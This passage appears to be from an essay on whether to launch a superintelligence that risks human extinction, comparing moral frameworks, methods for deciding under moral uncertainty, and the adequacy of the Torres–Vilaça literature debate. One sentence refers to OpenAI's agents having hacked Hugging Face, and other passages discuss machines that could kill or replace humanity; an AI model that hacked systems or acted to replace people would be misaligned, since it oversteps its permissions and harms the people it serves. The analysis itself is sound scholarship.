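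Kellis and Torres take a middle position. They are not convinced that Being Extinct would be bad in itself, but they think Going Extinct would probably involve enormous suffering and early death. Because health workers have a duty to protect their patients from both, they argue, the profession should do more to prevent such catastrophes. The World Medical Association also recognises that physicians have responsibilities to future generations.

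They propose a new medical specialty, which Kellis calls "extinction medicine". One of its tasks would be to describe in detail the biological ways humanity could die out. This could help governments prepare for an engineered virus, but it might also help someone make one, so the specialists would need strict rules about what to publish. They would have less to contribute on the goals of a superintelligence, which are a problem for engineers.

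## Reaching a decision when the frameworks disagree

The frameworks disagree about when to launch. The table lists each framework's verdict, assuming that the cures would reach everyone immediately, and an assumption that would change that verdict.

| Framework | Test case | What would change this | Small-probability variant | What would change this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence view | Launch now | Cures prevent less than about half of ordinary deaths in the decade | Launch now | The machine cures almost nobody |
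| Total view | Wait | Future lives contain more misery than happiness | Wait, if 10 quadrillion people could follow us | Later catastrophes would soon end humanity anyway |
| Buchak's risk-weighted rule, living people only | A tie | Slightly more risk aversion, which favours waiting | Launch now | Future people count too |
| Maximin | No clear answer | No risk remains after ten years, which favours waiting | Wait | A tiny risk remains after ten years |
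| Precaution against catastrophes | Wait and test | A rival is about to launch a more dangerous machine | Launch after a few weeks of tests | The one-in-a-million estimate is unreliable |
| Ex ante contractualism | Launch now | Being killed counts over seven times as much as dying of disease | Launch now | People have a right against any added risk of death |
| Risky medical treatment | Launch now | Success raises life expectancy to less than about 260 years | Launch now | Success doesn't lengthen life |
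| Medical research rules | Launch at neither date | Everyone consents, which might permit the later launch | Don't launch now | A review board treats the risk as minimal |
| Cost-benefit analysis | Spend heavily to shorten the wait | Money does little to lower the risk | Pay for some careful tests | The tests cost Americans more than $3.4 billion |

Counting the frameworks on each side would be a poor way to decide. The equivalence view, contractualism and the medical treatment model all leave out people who would never be born, so their verdicts in favour of launching now are not independent. Research could settle the factual assumptions, such as how quickly the cures would arrive, but no experiment can show whether future people count. A decision-maker who is unsure about that faces moral uncertainty.

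### Following the likeliest theory

Suppose the decision-maker has 60% credence, or degree of belief, in the equivalence view and 40% in the total view. The simplest method is to follow the more likely theory and launch now.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, object that this method's result depends on how finely one divides the theories. The decision-maker might learn that the person-affecting reasoning behind the equivalence view has two versions, one counting only people who already exist and the other counting everyone who will exist whatever the decision-maker does. If each version gets 30%, the total view becomes the favourite at 40%, and the decision-maker has to wait despite still thinking it 60% likely that launching now is right.

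Choosing the option most likely to be right avoids this problem, but it ignores how much is at stake. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Susan, who is evenly split on whether chimpanzee welfare matters. Two of her options are each permissible on one view and extremely wrong on the other, while a third is slightly wrong on both. The third seems the sensible choice, even though she is certain it is not the best.

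### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

MacAskill and colleagues propose treating moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. They propose that a decision-maker pick the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness, where choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing an option. The probabilities are the decision-maker's credences in each moral theory.

It can make sense to assign probabilities to moral theories even though, unlike the results of coin tosses, they are not true by chance. The thousandth digit of pi isn't a matter of chance either, but someone who hasn't worked it out can sensibly pay up to ten cents for a bet that pays $1 if the digit is a seven.

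To apply this method to the test case, the two theories need a common unit. A natural choice is the life of someone now alive, which both theories value. With immediate cures, launching now saves 300 million more living people, while waiting saves an expected 32 billion future people if 800 billion are at stake. The total view therefore favours waiting by 31.7 billion lives. With the stated credences, the overall advantage of waiting is:

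0.4 × 31.7 billion − 0.6 × 0.3 billion = 12.5 billion lives

Waiting would be the better choice even if the decision-maker had only 1% credence in the total view. With Sagan's 500 trillion future people, a credence of about one in 67,000 would be enough. In the small-probability variant, with 10 quadrillion future people, the decision-maker would need about 6% credence in the total view to favor waiting.

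### When one theory swamps the others

Greaves and Ord (2017) show in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* that this is a general pattern. On the total view, the value of preventing extinction grows without limit as the possible future population grows, but on the main rival theories they consider, the reasons for taking the risk stay within a fixed limit. So any credence above zero in the total view is enough to decide against taking the risk if the possible future population is large enough.

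In one example, humanity can expect to last another million years, with 7 billion people in each century. Everyone alive now gives up 0.1% of their lifetime well-being to lower the risk of extinction by one in 100,000. This sacrifice is equivalent to losing 7 million lives, and it saves an expected 700 million. The net gain is 693 million lives, so the total view favours the sacrifice 99 times as strongly as a person-affecting view opposes it.

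Swamping can also favour extinction. Someone with 40% credence in the total view and 10% in a critical-level theory that subtracts 10 from each person's well-being should act as if they had 50% credence in a critical-level theory that subtracts 2 instead. If each future life had a well-being of 1, a large enough future population would make preventing extinction look like a mistake.

The problem of fanaticism is worst for theories with infinite stakes. A decision-maker might have a tiny credence that killing is infinitely wrong, and another tiny credence that failing to save people is infinitely wrong. The calculation then gives no answer. MacAskill and colleagues reply that fanaticism is just as much a problem under uncertainty about facts, so any solution for that case should also work for moral uncertainty.

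It seems reasonable to follow the theory with far more at stake when our credence in it is 40%, but at one in 67,000 the argument for doing so looks more like Pascal's mugging. The moral theory takes the place of the stranger who promises a huge but improbable reward.

### Putting the theories on the same scale

Normalising prevents swamping by rescaling the theories so that none gets extra influence just because its numbers are large. The simplest version gives each theory's best available option a score of 1 and its worst a score of 0. With only two launch dates, the date favoured by the more likely theory always wins, but adding a third, say a five-year delay that would lower the extinction risk to 2%, can change the result.

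| Launch date | Deaths among the living | Lives lost, including future people | Score on the equivalence view | Score on the total view | Score weighted 60:40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 400 million | 40.4 billion | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| In five years | 470 million | 16.5 billion | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| In ten years | 700 million | 8.7 billion | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |

The five-year delay comes fairly close to the best option on both theories, though it is not the best for the living or for humanity as a whole. It ranks first for any credence in the equivalence view between about 24% and 76%. Without rescaling, the ten-year delay would still rank first.

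Giving every theory the same best and worst scores can make one theory too influential. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Sophie, who could save her family by lying to a murderer. She has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism that limits how good or bad an outcome can be, and 1% in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. If both theories have the same range, telling one lie becomes as bad as making 10 billion people live in agony, so she must tell the truth. MacAskill and colleagues prefer to give theories equal variance, a measure of how widely a theory's scores are spread around their average.

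They recommend rescaling theories only when the theories have no common unit. The equivalence view and the total view seem to share one, because both can give the same value to saving a living person. Rescaling them would discard information about the stakes.

But even with a common unit, people can compare theories in more than one way. Someone who used to value a human 10,000 times as much as an animal might decide that the two matter equally, either because animals matter far more than they had thought or because humans matter far less. Similarly, someone who used to give future people a little weight and now accepts the total view could raise the value of future people or lower the value of living people. If they lower the value of living people, the total view is much less likely to swamp other theories.

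### Bargaining and dividing resources

Bostrom (2009) suggested another method, the moral parliament, which he called a metaphor rather than an exact solution. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to the decision-maker's credence in it, and the delegates negotiate and vote. In the example, the equivalence view would have 60 delegates and the total view would have 40.

Under ordinary majority voting, the 60 delegates could ignore the other 40. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) therefore suggests that the delegates negotiate as if a lottery would decide, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. The option with the most votes then wins, but the imaginary delegates don't know this. Both groups would prefer a five-year delay to a lottery with a 60% chance of launching now and a 40% chance of waiting ten years, so they would agree on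 the five-year delay.

A formula from economics gives the same answer. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply the Nash bargaining solution. It starts from what each theory would get if bargaining failed, here a score of 0. The decision-maker raises each theory's gain to the power of their credence in it and multiplies the results:

(gain on the equivalence view)<sup>0.6</sup> × (gain on the total view)<sup>0.4</sup>

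The five-year delay scores about 0.76. Launching now and waiting ten years both score 0, because each produces no gain under one of the theories. Making the future a million times larger would not give the total view more weight, since multiplying all its gains by the same number leaves the ranking unchanged.

If there were only two dates, however, the formula would recommend the lottery itself, and few people would want to settle humanity's future by drawing lots.

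The result of bargaining also depends on which decisions one combines. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Jenny must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give money to homeless people or use it to reduce extinction risk. She is evenly split between utilitarianism, on which the choice about money matters much more, and common-sense morality, on which not killing matters much more. If she bargains over each choice separately, she should toss a coin for each. If she combines them, she should refrain from killing and spend the money on extinction risk, which follows each theory on the choice that matters more under that theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is worse than at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness.

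*Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) explores a version in which each theory first gets a share of the decision-maker's resources in proportion to their credence in it. A foundation with $10 million and the 60:40 credences could start by giving $6 million to malaria nets and $4 million to AI safety. The method suits the disputes about budgets, but a launch cannot be divided this way.

Maximising expected choiceworthiness would usually mean giving the whole $10 million to one cause, unless each extra dollar did less good than the last. The Nash formula can favour a split even without diminishing returns. But it then scores the split no higher than a gamble with a 60% chance of spending everything on nets and a 40% chance of spending everything on AI safety, and people who want to divide their donations rarely think such a gamble would do just as well.

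### Policies that different theories support

A decision-maker may not need to weigh the theories if they support the same policy for different reasons. Greaves and Ord give the example of someone who wants the highest average well-being across everyone who ever lives. Living standards have risen so much that further generations at today's level would raise that average, so this person has a reason to want humanity to survive, as supporters of the total view do.

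Governments have a further reason to look for such policies because they have to justify their laws to citizens with different moral views. *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification* (Barrett and Schmidt, 2024) brings together research on that problem and on moral uncertainty.

A delay that depends on safety progress is a good test. Suppose the decision-maker postpones the launch until independent testers estimate the extinction risk at 1% or less. The delay ends early if another year's work is likely to lower the risk by less than 0.8 percentage points. About 0.78% of the population dies each year from ordinary causes, so a year of delay that lowers the risk by 0.8 points is expected to save slightly more living people than die during it.

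An equivalence theorist can accept this policy because it reduces expected deaths among the living, by nearly half if the risk falls to 1% in two years. Someone using the medical treatment model can accept it for nearly the same reason. The policy offers supporters of the total view more protection for future people, and it offers supporters of precaution tests before an irreversible step. A research review board would welcome the delay but would still object to a launch without consent.

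The policy has broad support among the frameworks, but the simplest form of ex ante contractualism doesn't support it. Each year of waiting lowers an 80-year-old's chance of survival by about six percentage points on average, which is more than the entire 5% risk of launching now, so 80-year-olds still have the strongest complaint.

### Whether the agreement is shallow

People who accept the delay may still want different things from it. Two people could both support a delay "to prevent human extinction" even if one counts conscious AI successors as human and the other counts only *Homo sapiens*. The first might want researchers to spend the delay making the machine a worthy successor, while the second might want them to make sure that it never replaces us. A machine that would gradually replace humans with happy AI systems could pass the first person's safety test and fail the second's.

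An equivalence theorist who expects immediate cures and a supporter of the total view may also disagree about when the delay should end. They agree at the start only because early progress lowers the risk fast enough for both. If progress slows to half a percentage point a year, the equivalence theorist will want to launch. With 800 billion future people at stake, the supporter of the total view will want to continue the delay as long as each year lowers the risk by more than about 0.008 percentage points.

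The agreement still has value. Two years of successful testing would save lives even if everyone quarrelled afterwards, and people can keep a contract that they signed for different reasons. But the wording matters. People who want to wait will already have lost the decision if the launch goes ahead automatically when progress slows, and people who want the cures may face a permanent delay if the launch needs a new vote.

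Anthropic's six-week delay avoided most of these difficulties because the company didn't need its rivals' consent. A delay that binds several companies or governments would require them to agree on a test, the meaning of "human" and what happens if progress stalls. They should negotiate all three before the delay begins, while those who want cures and those who want safety can still offer each other concessions.

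## Judging whether the literature is adequate

A decision-maker who relies on philosophers and bioethicists needs a way to tell whether they have studied the question well enough. Torres, who writes about extinction and AI, wrote in 2025 that bioethicists had not adequately examined whether it would be bad for a superintelligence to kill everyone, and that philosophers lacked a "robust theoretical framework" for answering. Vilaça, who co-wrote the papers on AI successors and charismatic threats, replied in 2026 that such a claim needs proof from a literature review. His two Google Scholar searches returned 259 and 174 results.

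### Torres and Vilaça

Torres doesn't describe a search, so readers can't tell which journals or databases Torres checked. The article has more than 80 references, but 27 of them support statistics about violence, poverty and disease that help explain why some people think the world would be better without humans. Torres also has a reason to find a gap in the literature, because the article proposes Torres's own classification of views to fill it.

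Vilaça is therefore right to ask for evidence. Anyone who reports that something is absent should say where they looked and for how long. Vilaça does make Torres sound more confident than the original by quoting the sentence about bioethicists without the words "in my view". But that qualification doesn't remove the need for evidence, and Torres's abstract makes a similar claim about philosophers without it.

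His own search counts are very weak evidence, however. One search was for works containing both "artificial superintelligence" and "theoretical framework", and the other added the word "ethics". Neither search included a term for extinction. Google Scholar often searches the full text, so a study of how nurses adopt new software would count if it had a section called "Theoretical framework" and mentioned artificial superintelligence once. A philosopher's paper on why extinction is bad would be missed unless it used both phrases. Adding "ethics" also narrows the search, so the 174 works should be among the 259 rather than additional to them.

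The searches covered 2000 to 2024. That is a fair limit for judging what Torres could have read, but it leaves out much of the work that matters most now, including the papers by Häggström, Vredenburgh and Bostrom on whether to take the risk.

Vilaça admits that some of the results may be irrelevant, but he doesn't report reading any of them. He could have learned much more by reading 50 at random. If five had been relevant, he could have estimated that there were about 26 relevant works in total, though with such a small sample the true number could easily be half or twice that.

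The only neglected work he names is his own 2025 paper with Agar. His six references are three works by Torres (one with a co-author), two that he co-wrote himself, and a book on logic. A short reply can hardly avoid citing its target, but this one doesn't point readers to the literature that would prove Torres wrong. Torres does not seem to have published a response.

Claims like Torres's are common, because authors want to show that their work is needed. Yang and colleagues write that mature theories of the relationship between humanity and superintelligence are still lacking. Kellis (2025), in *Existential Health Care Ethics*, writes that most clinicians do not know about the ethics of extinction, without citing a survey. Neither describes a literature search.

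### Stating the claim and finding the works

A better assessment starts by specifying the field, the question and the standard of adequacy. For example, Shiller's 2017 defence of replacing humanity with artificial beings appeared in the journal *Bioethics*. Bioethics has therefore discussed the subject if a paper's field is determined by the journal, but perhaps not if it is determined by the author's profession.

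"Adequately examined" is just as flexible. It could mean that somebody has published on the question, that each main view has defenders and critics, or that a decision-maker can find the main reasons for and against each option. The last standard is the most useful to someone choosing a launch date.

Different fields use different words for the same thing, so the search needs synonyms. A reviewer could require at least one term from each row of this table.

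| Part of the question | Search terms |
|---|---|
| The machine | superintelligence, artificial general intelligence, AGI, advanced AI, rogue AI |
| The outcome | extinction, existential risk, existential catastrophe, omnicide, end of humanity |
| The ethics | ethics, moral, wrong, permissible, value, duty |

The history of medical ethics shows why literature searches need synonyms. According to Kellis, Van Rensselaer Potter used the word "bioethics" in 1970 for a new "science of survival" that would combine biology, ecology and ethics. A rival version, the Georgetown model, focused on clinical practice and research. Both remained largely separate from the work of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, which argued that doctors have a duty to prevent global catastrophe. Health campaigners against nuclear weapons usually called this duty "social responsibility", so a search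 for "extinction" could miss much of what they wrote.

Other search terms are too broad. A search for "existential risk" would return the report by Yang and colleagues, which is mostly not about extinction. They call the risk from superintelligence existential mainly because it could change how people exist, rather than because everyone might die.

The search should cover PhilPapers for philosophy, PubMed for medicine, a general database such as Scopus, preprint collections and internet forums. Citing an earlier review, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) note that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate about AI and existential risk. Some of the best objections to Bostrom's surgery analogy, for instance, came from readers' comments.

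Reviewers should set a rule for which works to include before they start reading. They might accept anything that gives at least one reason for or against risking extinction from AI, and reject works that only mention the danger in passing. Two people should apply the rule separately and then discuss their disagreements.

Readers can test a literature search by checking whether it finds papers they already know. If they list 20 relevant papers and the search misses five, it is probably missing at least a quarter of the literature, since the papers they know are likely to be the easiest to find.

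### Collecting the reasons

Sofaer and Strech (2011), in *The Need for Systematic Reviews of Reasons*, argue that people who make ethical decisions in health care need a new kind of review, one that collects every reason authors give for and against a conclusion. A reviewer can't average ethical arguments the way a medical review can combine all the studies of smoking and cancer to find out whether smoking causes cancer.

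*How to write a systematic review of reasons* sets out a method, including how to word the question and decide which works are eligible. One of its sample questions is whether people injured in medical research should have a legal right to compensation. *Conscientious objection to participation in abortion by midwives and nurses* (Fleming, Frith and colleagues, 2018) is an example of such a review.

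A reviewer of the literature on extinction would record reasons that informal surveys tend to leave out. The philosopher Günther Anders, for example, argued that extinction would be a second death for everyone who had already died, because nobody would be left to remember them. The table lists this reason and three others, along with whether each would still apply if the scenario changed.

| Reason | Does it make extinction worse than the deaths alone? | Does it still apply if conscious machines replace us? |
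|---|---|---|
| Many good lives would never happen | Yes | Less, if the machines live well |
| Nobody would remember the dead | Yes | Perhaps not, if the machines keep our history |
| Nobody would be able to take moral responsibility | Yes | Not if the machines can |
| Nobody would exist to suffer from humanity's absence | No | Only partly, since the machines might miss us |

The last column shows a gap that a count of papers would miss. Philosophers developed most of these reasons for a world with nobody in it, and they still need to work out how far the reasons apply to a world controlled by machines.

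Counting the authors who give a reason doesn't measure its strength, since authors may repeat a bad argument more often than a good one. A review of reasons can give a decision-maker a fuller list of considerations, but the decision-maker still has to judge how much each one matters.

Reviewers can also misdescribe what they read. *Did we describe what you meant?* (Mertz, Sofaer and Strech, 2014) reports a study to validate one such review. A similar check would be useful for writing on extinction. Vilaça complains that Torres links the paper Vilaça wrote with Lavazza to "digital eugenics", a term Torres has used for wanting to do away with biology altogether. That paper had proposed successors only for the case where humanity could not avoid extinction.

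Bareis and colleagues use the same paper as an example of longtermist reasoning, although its argument starts from the intrinsic value of humans rather than the number of future lives. Torres and Bareis and colleagues might each have avoided the problem by sending Lavazza and Vilaça a one-sentence summary to check.

### Reporting and checking the review

The usual reporting standard for systematic reviews in medicine is PRISMA, a checklist of 27 items. Reviewers who follow it give their full search terms for each database, the date of each search, the number of works they excluded at each stage, and their sources of funding. Researchers have also drafted a version for reviews of ethics, called PRISMA-Ethics.

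By this standard, Vilaça did better than Torres. He gives his exact search terms, the range of years and the date of his search, 4 December 2025, so anyone can repeat the search and identify its flaws.

A reviewer also needs to check the quality of the works and how independent they are of one another. Ten papers from one institute with one donor are weaker evidence of wide agreement than ten from unconnected authors. Kellis thinks longtermism and the study of existential risk dominate discussion of extinction because some wealthy technologists support them. Funding can affect which arguments people have time to develop, though its source doesn't make an argument wrong.

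Self-citation needs similar care. Someone who has studied extinction for years will cite their own work, and a newcomer may have none to cite. Self-citation becomes a problem when an author supports a disputed claim only by citing their own earlier statement of it.

The reviewer can then choose a verdict. When there is plenty of good work, the literature is strong if experts broadly agree and unsettled if they still disagree. It is scattered if the good work lies in several fields whose researchers pay little attention to one another, thin if there are only a few works and few replies to them, and absent if a proper search finds nothing.

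How to improve the literature depends on why it is inadequate. A thin literature needs more research, and a scattered one may only need somebody to bring it together. Neither more research nor synthesis is likely to help with an unsettled literature such as population ethics, where new papers may disagree as much as existing ones.

### What existing surveys cover

No published review seems to have applied this whole procedure to the ethics of extinction by superintelligence, but several surveys cover parts of the subject. The table describes two reviews of academic writing, a special issue of a medical ethics journal, and a bibliography started by researchers at the University of Cambridge.

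| Survey | Sample | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Bareis and colleagues, 2026 | 81 articles in English from Scopus and Web of Science, found in September 2024 | At least two of the three researchers read each article and filled in a coding sheet |
| Discourse analysis of writing on the ethics of artificial general intelligence, 2021 | 81 articles and books from an engineering database and a philosophy database, found in 2019 | One researcher grouped passages about ethics into themes |
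| AMA Journal of Ethics issue, August 2025 | Articles on human extinction and health care | An editor put the issue together, without a systematic search |
| The Existential Risk Research Assessment | About 10,000 abstracts in its first ten months | About 50 people judged their relevance, with help from machine learning |

Bareis and colleagues give the most detail about their search. They found 74 works in Web of Science and 159 in Scopus. Removing 45 duplicates left 188, of which they excluded 107 that did not fit their criteria.

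The overlap between the databases gives a rough idea of how much the search missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and counting how many turn up in a second catch. If the two databases were independent samples, the same method would give 74 × 159 ÷ 45, or about 260 works that match the search terms. The search would then have missed roughly 70 of them. The real number is probably higher, because works in well-known journals are more likely to appear in both databases. The estimate also leaves out works that use different terms.

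Bareis and colleagues found that many of the 81 articles define AI by comparing it with humans, or assume that it will become conscious. Estimates of probabilities and dates are very common, but almost none of the articles discuss what AI development depends on, such as chips, investment, infrastructure and politics. They conclude that the scenarios in these articles are "wishful worries" rather than plausible futures that policymakers must prioritise.

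This conclusion goes further than the evidence. An article about the ethics of extinction can leave out the supply of chips and still have a plausible scenario, just as an article about the ethics of nuclear war can leave out the supply of uranium. The review's search also ended in September 2024, nearly two years before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, so it couldn't cover how newer systems behave.

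Bareis and colleagues also make some careless errors. They call the program that mastered the board game Go "Aleph Alpha", which is a German AI company; the program was AlphaGo. They also credit the investor Marc Andreessen with helping to bring existential risk into the centre of US policy, although he has publicly dismissed the idea that AI will kill everyone. These errors don't affect the coding of the 81 articles, but they are a reason to check the paper's account of the political debate.

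The review's main limitation for the dispute between Torres and Vilaça is that the researchers coded the articles for definitions, probabilities and background conditions, not for why extinction would be bad or who may risk it. They have published the full list of articles, so somebody could make progress with little effort by coding the same 81 again for the ethical reasons each gives. The German research ministry funded the review, and the researchers declare no competing interests. They acknowledge that critics of the existential-risk debate seem to publish outside the databases used for the review.

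The 2021 discourse analysis covers more ethics. It compares works from an engineering database with works from a philosophy database. Writers in both groups treated existential risk as the central ethical problem of artificial general intelligence and emphasised duties to future generations. Those in the engineering group were more willing to leave control to technical experts, while those in the philosophy group preferred democratic decisions and trusted predictions less.

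By 2019, extinction from AI was a common topic in philosophy databases, which counts against a careless version of Torres's claim. But much of the discussion of moral theories concerned which rules or values to give the machine. Even an excellent paper on whether an AI should follow fixed rules may not help anyone decide whether to launch an AI that has a 5% chance of causing extinction.

The comparison between engineers and philosophers is also imprecise. The researcher sorted the works by database rather than by the author's training, so the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy appears in both groups. Because one person did all the coding, nobody knows whether a second reader would have found the same themes.

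Another kind of survey examines how people talk about the danger. *Talking existential risk into being* (Westerstrand, Westerstrand and Koskinen, 2024) applies ideas from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas to the argument that AI could threaten humanity's existence. According to the paper, this argument has become influential in both companies and public bodies. Work like this can show why an argument spreads, but a decision-maker would still need to know whether the argument is sound.

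The AMA Journal of Ethics issue is the best evidence that bioethicists have started to discuss extinction directly. It includes articles on nuclear war, environmental threats and infectious disease, according to AMA's *Amid nuclear and climate threats, what duties do physicians have?* (2025). None of these articles mentions AI in its title, and neither do the more general articles by Kellis and Torres.

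The articles in the issue are also less independent than a list of them suggests. According to the AMA Journal of Ethics' *Ethics Talk* (2025), Kellis curated the issue, wrote its editorial and an article proposing extinction medicine, and co-wrote another article with Torres. Torres wrote another article alone, and four of the editorial's 47 references are to works by Torres. The journal's *Editorial Fellow Interview* (2025) describes Kellis as a medical student whose research aims to establish extinction medicine as a specialty.

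None of this is improper, and someone has to start a new field. But four articles by two collaborators are weaker evidence of what bioethicists think than four by people working independently would be. Any replies will have to appear elsewhere, because the journal was to publish nothing new after December 2025, according to a notice on its page *Religion and health care*.

The Existential Risk Research Assessment, by contrast, screened far more works than any of the other surveys, across every kind of existential risk. But it is a bibliography, so it only identifies relevant papers. Someone who wanted to know whether anyone had applied contractualism to superintelligence would still have to read them.

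### Work from outside the West

Bareis and colleagues excluded works not in English, so their review can't show what Chinese or Brazilian authors have written in their own languages. The language limit also affects the dispute, because Vilaça's reply used only English search terms, even though it had Brazilian public funding.

The report by Yang and colleagues, from Fudan University in Shanghai, shows what such reviews can miss. It draws on Chinese philosophers such as Zhao Tingyang, who writes about events so large that they change how civilisations live. It also uses the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk's account of the shared spaces people inhabit. Sloterdijk calls intimate relationships "bubbles", large communities such as nations and religions "globes", and modern society, where people are both connected and isolated, "foam".

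Yang and colleagues argue that living with AI creates new spaces of this kind, and that the danger develops inside them. They give the example of a man who became emotionally attached to Google's chatbot Gemini and later died by suicide. His father then sued Google. They think estimating an event's likelihood and severity is not enough, because AI can gradually change the judgment of the people making the estimates.

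The proposed remedy is a kind of contract between humans and machines. Software would monitor ethical conflicts, suspend those it could not resolve and pass them to people for a decision. This contract has little in common with contractualism about risk.

The proposal is original, and the point about judgment could matter for the test case. If people spent the ten years of waiting in close contact with persuasive AI systems, their consent to a launch at the end might mean less. But the proposal is much weaker as a response to extinction. A machine powerful enough to kill everyone might not keep the contract, and the report's account of relationships is of little use once one side is dead.

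Yang and colleagues say their approach to AI ethics is ultimately meant to help build a country strong in science and technology. A reviewer should note that interest, just as they would the commercial interests of an American company.

*AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?* (Zhu, 2022) is a better starting point for a search because it systematically reviews Chinese academic writing on AI ethics. It opens with a 2019 debate in which Elon Musk called AI the biggest existential threat to humanity and the Chinese entrepreneur Jack Ma wanted people to embrace AI. The review covers AI ethics in general, so someone would still have to find out how many of the reviewed works discuss extinction.

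African philosophy has a smaller place in the English-language debate, mostly through Jecker and colleagues' use of ubuntu. Most reviewers have not looked for non-Western work on extinction, so it would be a mistake to call it absent. There appears to be little of it in English, and its extent in other languages is unknown.

### The coverage grid

The verdicts on each framework in the grid below are provisional because nobody has run the full search. The grid separates work on risk or extinction in general from work that applies the framework to extinction by superintelligence.

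| Framework | In general | Applied to superintelligence | Most useful missing work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theories of what is good | Unsettled | Thin | Whether each reason against extinction still holds if machines replace us |
| Rules for tiny probabilities | Unsettled | Thin | When a one-in-a-million estimate deserves any trust |
| Precautionary principle | Unsettled | Thin | How to add up the risks of many releases |
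| Rules on imposing risk | Unsettled | Thin | How much worse killing is than letting die when everyone is in danger |
| Risky medical treatment | Strong | Thin | A model with realistic death rates and unequal access to cures |
| Rules of medical research | Strong | Nearly absent | What a review board should require before a launch |
| Setting priorities | Unsettled | Scattered | How much risk a given amount of money removes |
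| Moral uncertainty | Unsettled | Nearly absent | A comparison of realistic launch policies |

Philosophers have argued about the value of humanity's survival since at least Sidgwick, and the general literature on it is large, though younger than the subject might suggest. Torres explains that before the 19th century most people in the West thought human extinction was impossible. They believed in a "Great Chain of Being", a complete order of creatures that reflected God's perfection and could never lose a link. Torres adds that philosophers have systematically explored a range of alternatives to longtermism and transhumanism only since about 2015.

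The literature specifically on superintelligence is much smaller. The debate about AI successors, for example, consists mostly of Lavazza and Vilaça's proposal, a few critics such as Erler and Glannon, and their replies. The medical treatment model depends heavily on a single paper by Bostrom.

There is a fair amount of literature on priorities, but it is scattered across fields. Bioethicists have argued that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, political scientists have tested whether it does, and economists have calculated how much to spend on reducing the risk. Someone who read only the medical ethics journals could easily conclude that nobody had tested the distraction claim.

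On this evidence, Torres is roughly right about bioethics, where there is little direct work on extinction by superintelligence. The claim about philosophers is too strong, because they have several well-developed frameworks, and Torres's own classification depends on decades of earlier arguments by Narveson, Parfit, Benatar and others. But philosophers have mostly not applied these frameworks to AI in detail. Vilaça is right that Torres should have searched the literature before claiming a gap, though a proper search would probably have confirmed part of the claim.

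A gap in the literature matters more if filling it could change the decision. In the test case, what contractualism implies depends on how much worse it is to be killed than to die of disease, so more work on that comparison could reverse the conclusion. Another paper on whether Bostrom's or Finneron-Burns's definition of humanity is better would make no difference, because everyone dies and the machine has no experiences.

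Mistakes also go uncorrected when a literature is small. Bostrom's launch dates, Cappelen and colleagues' range of risks and Jones's safety budget all appear to contain calculation errors. In a larger field, rival researchers would probably have found such errors quickly. Anyone basing a decision on one of these works should redo the arithmetic first.
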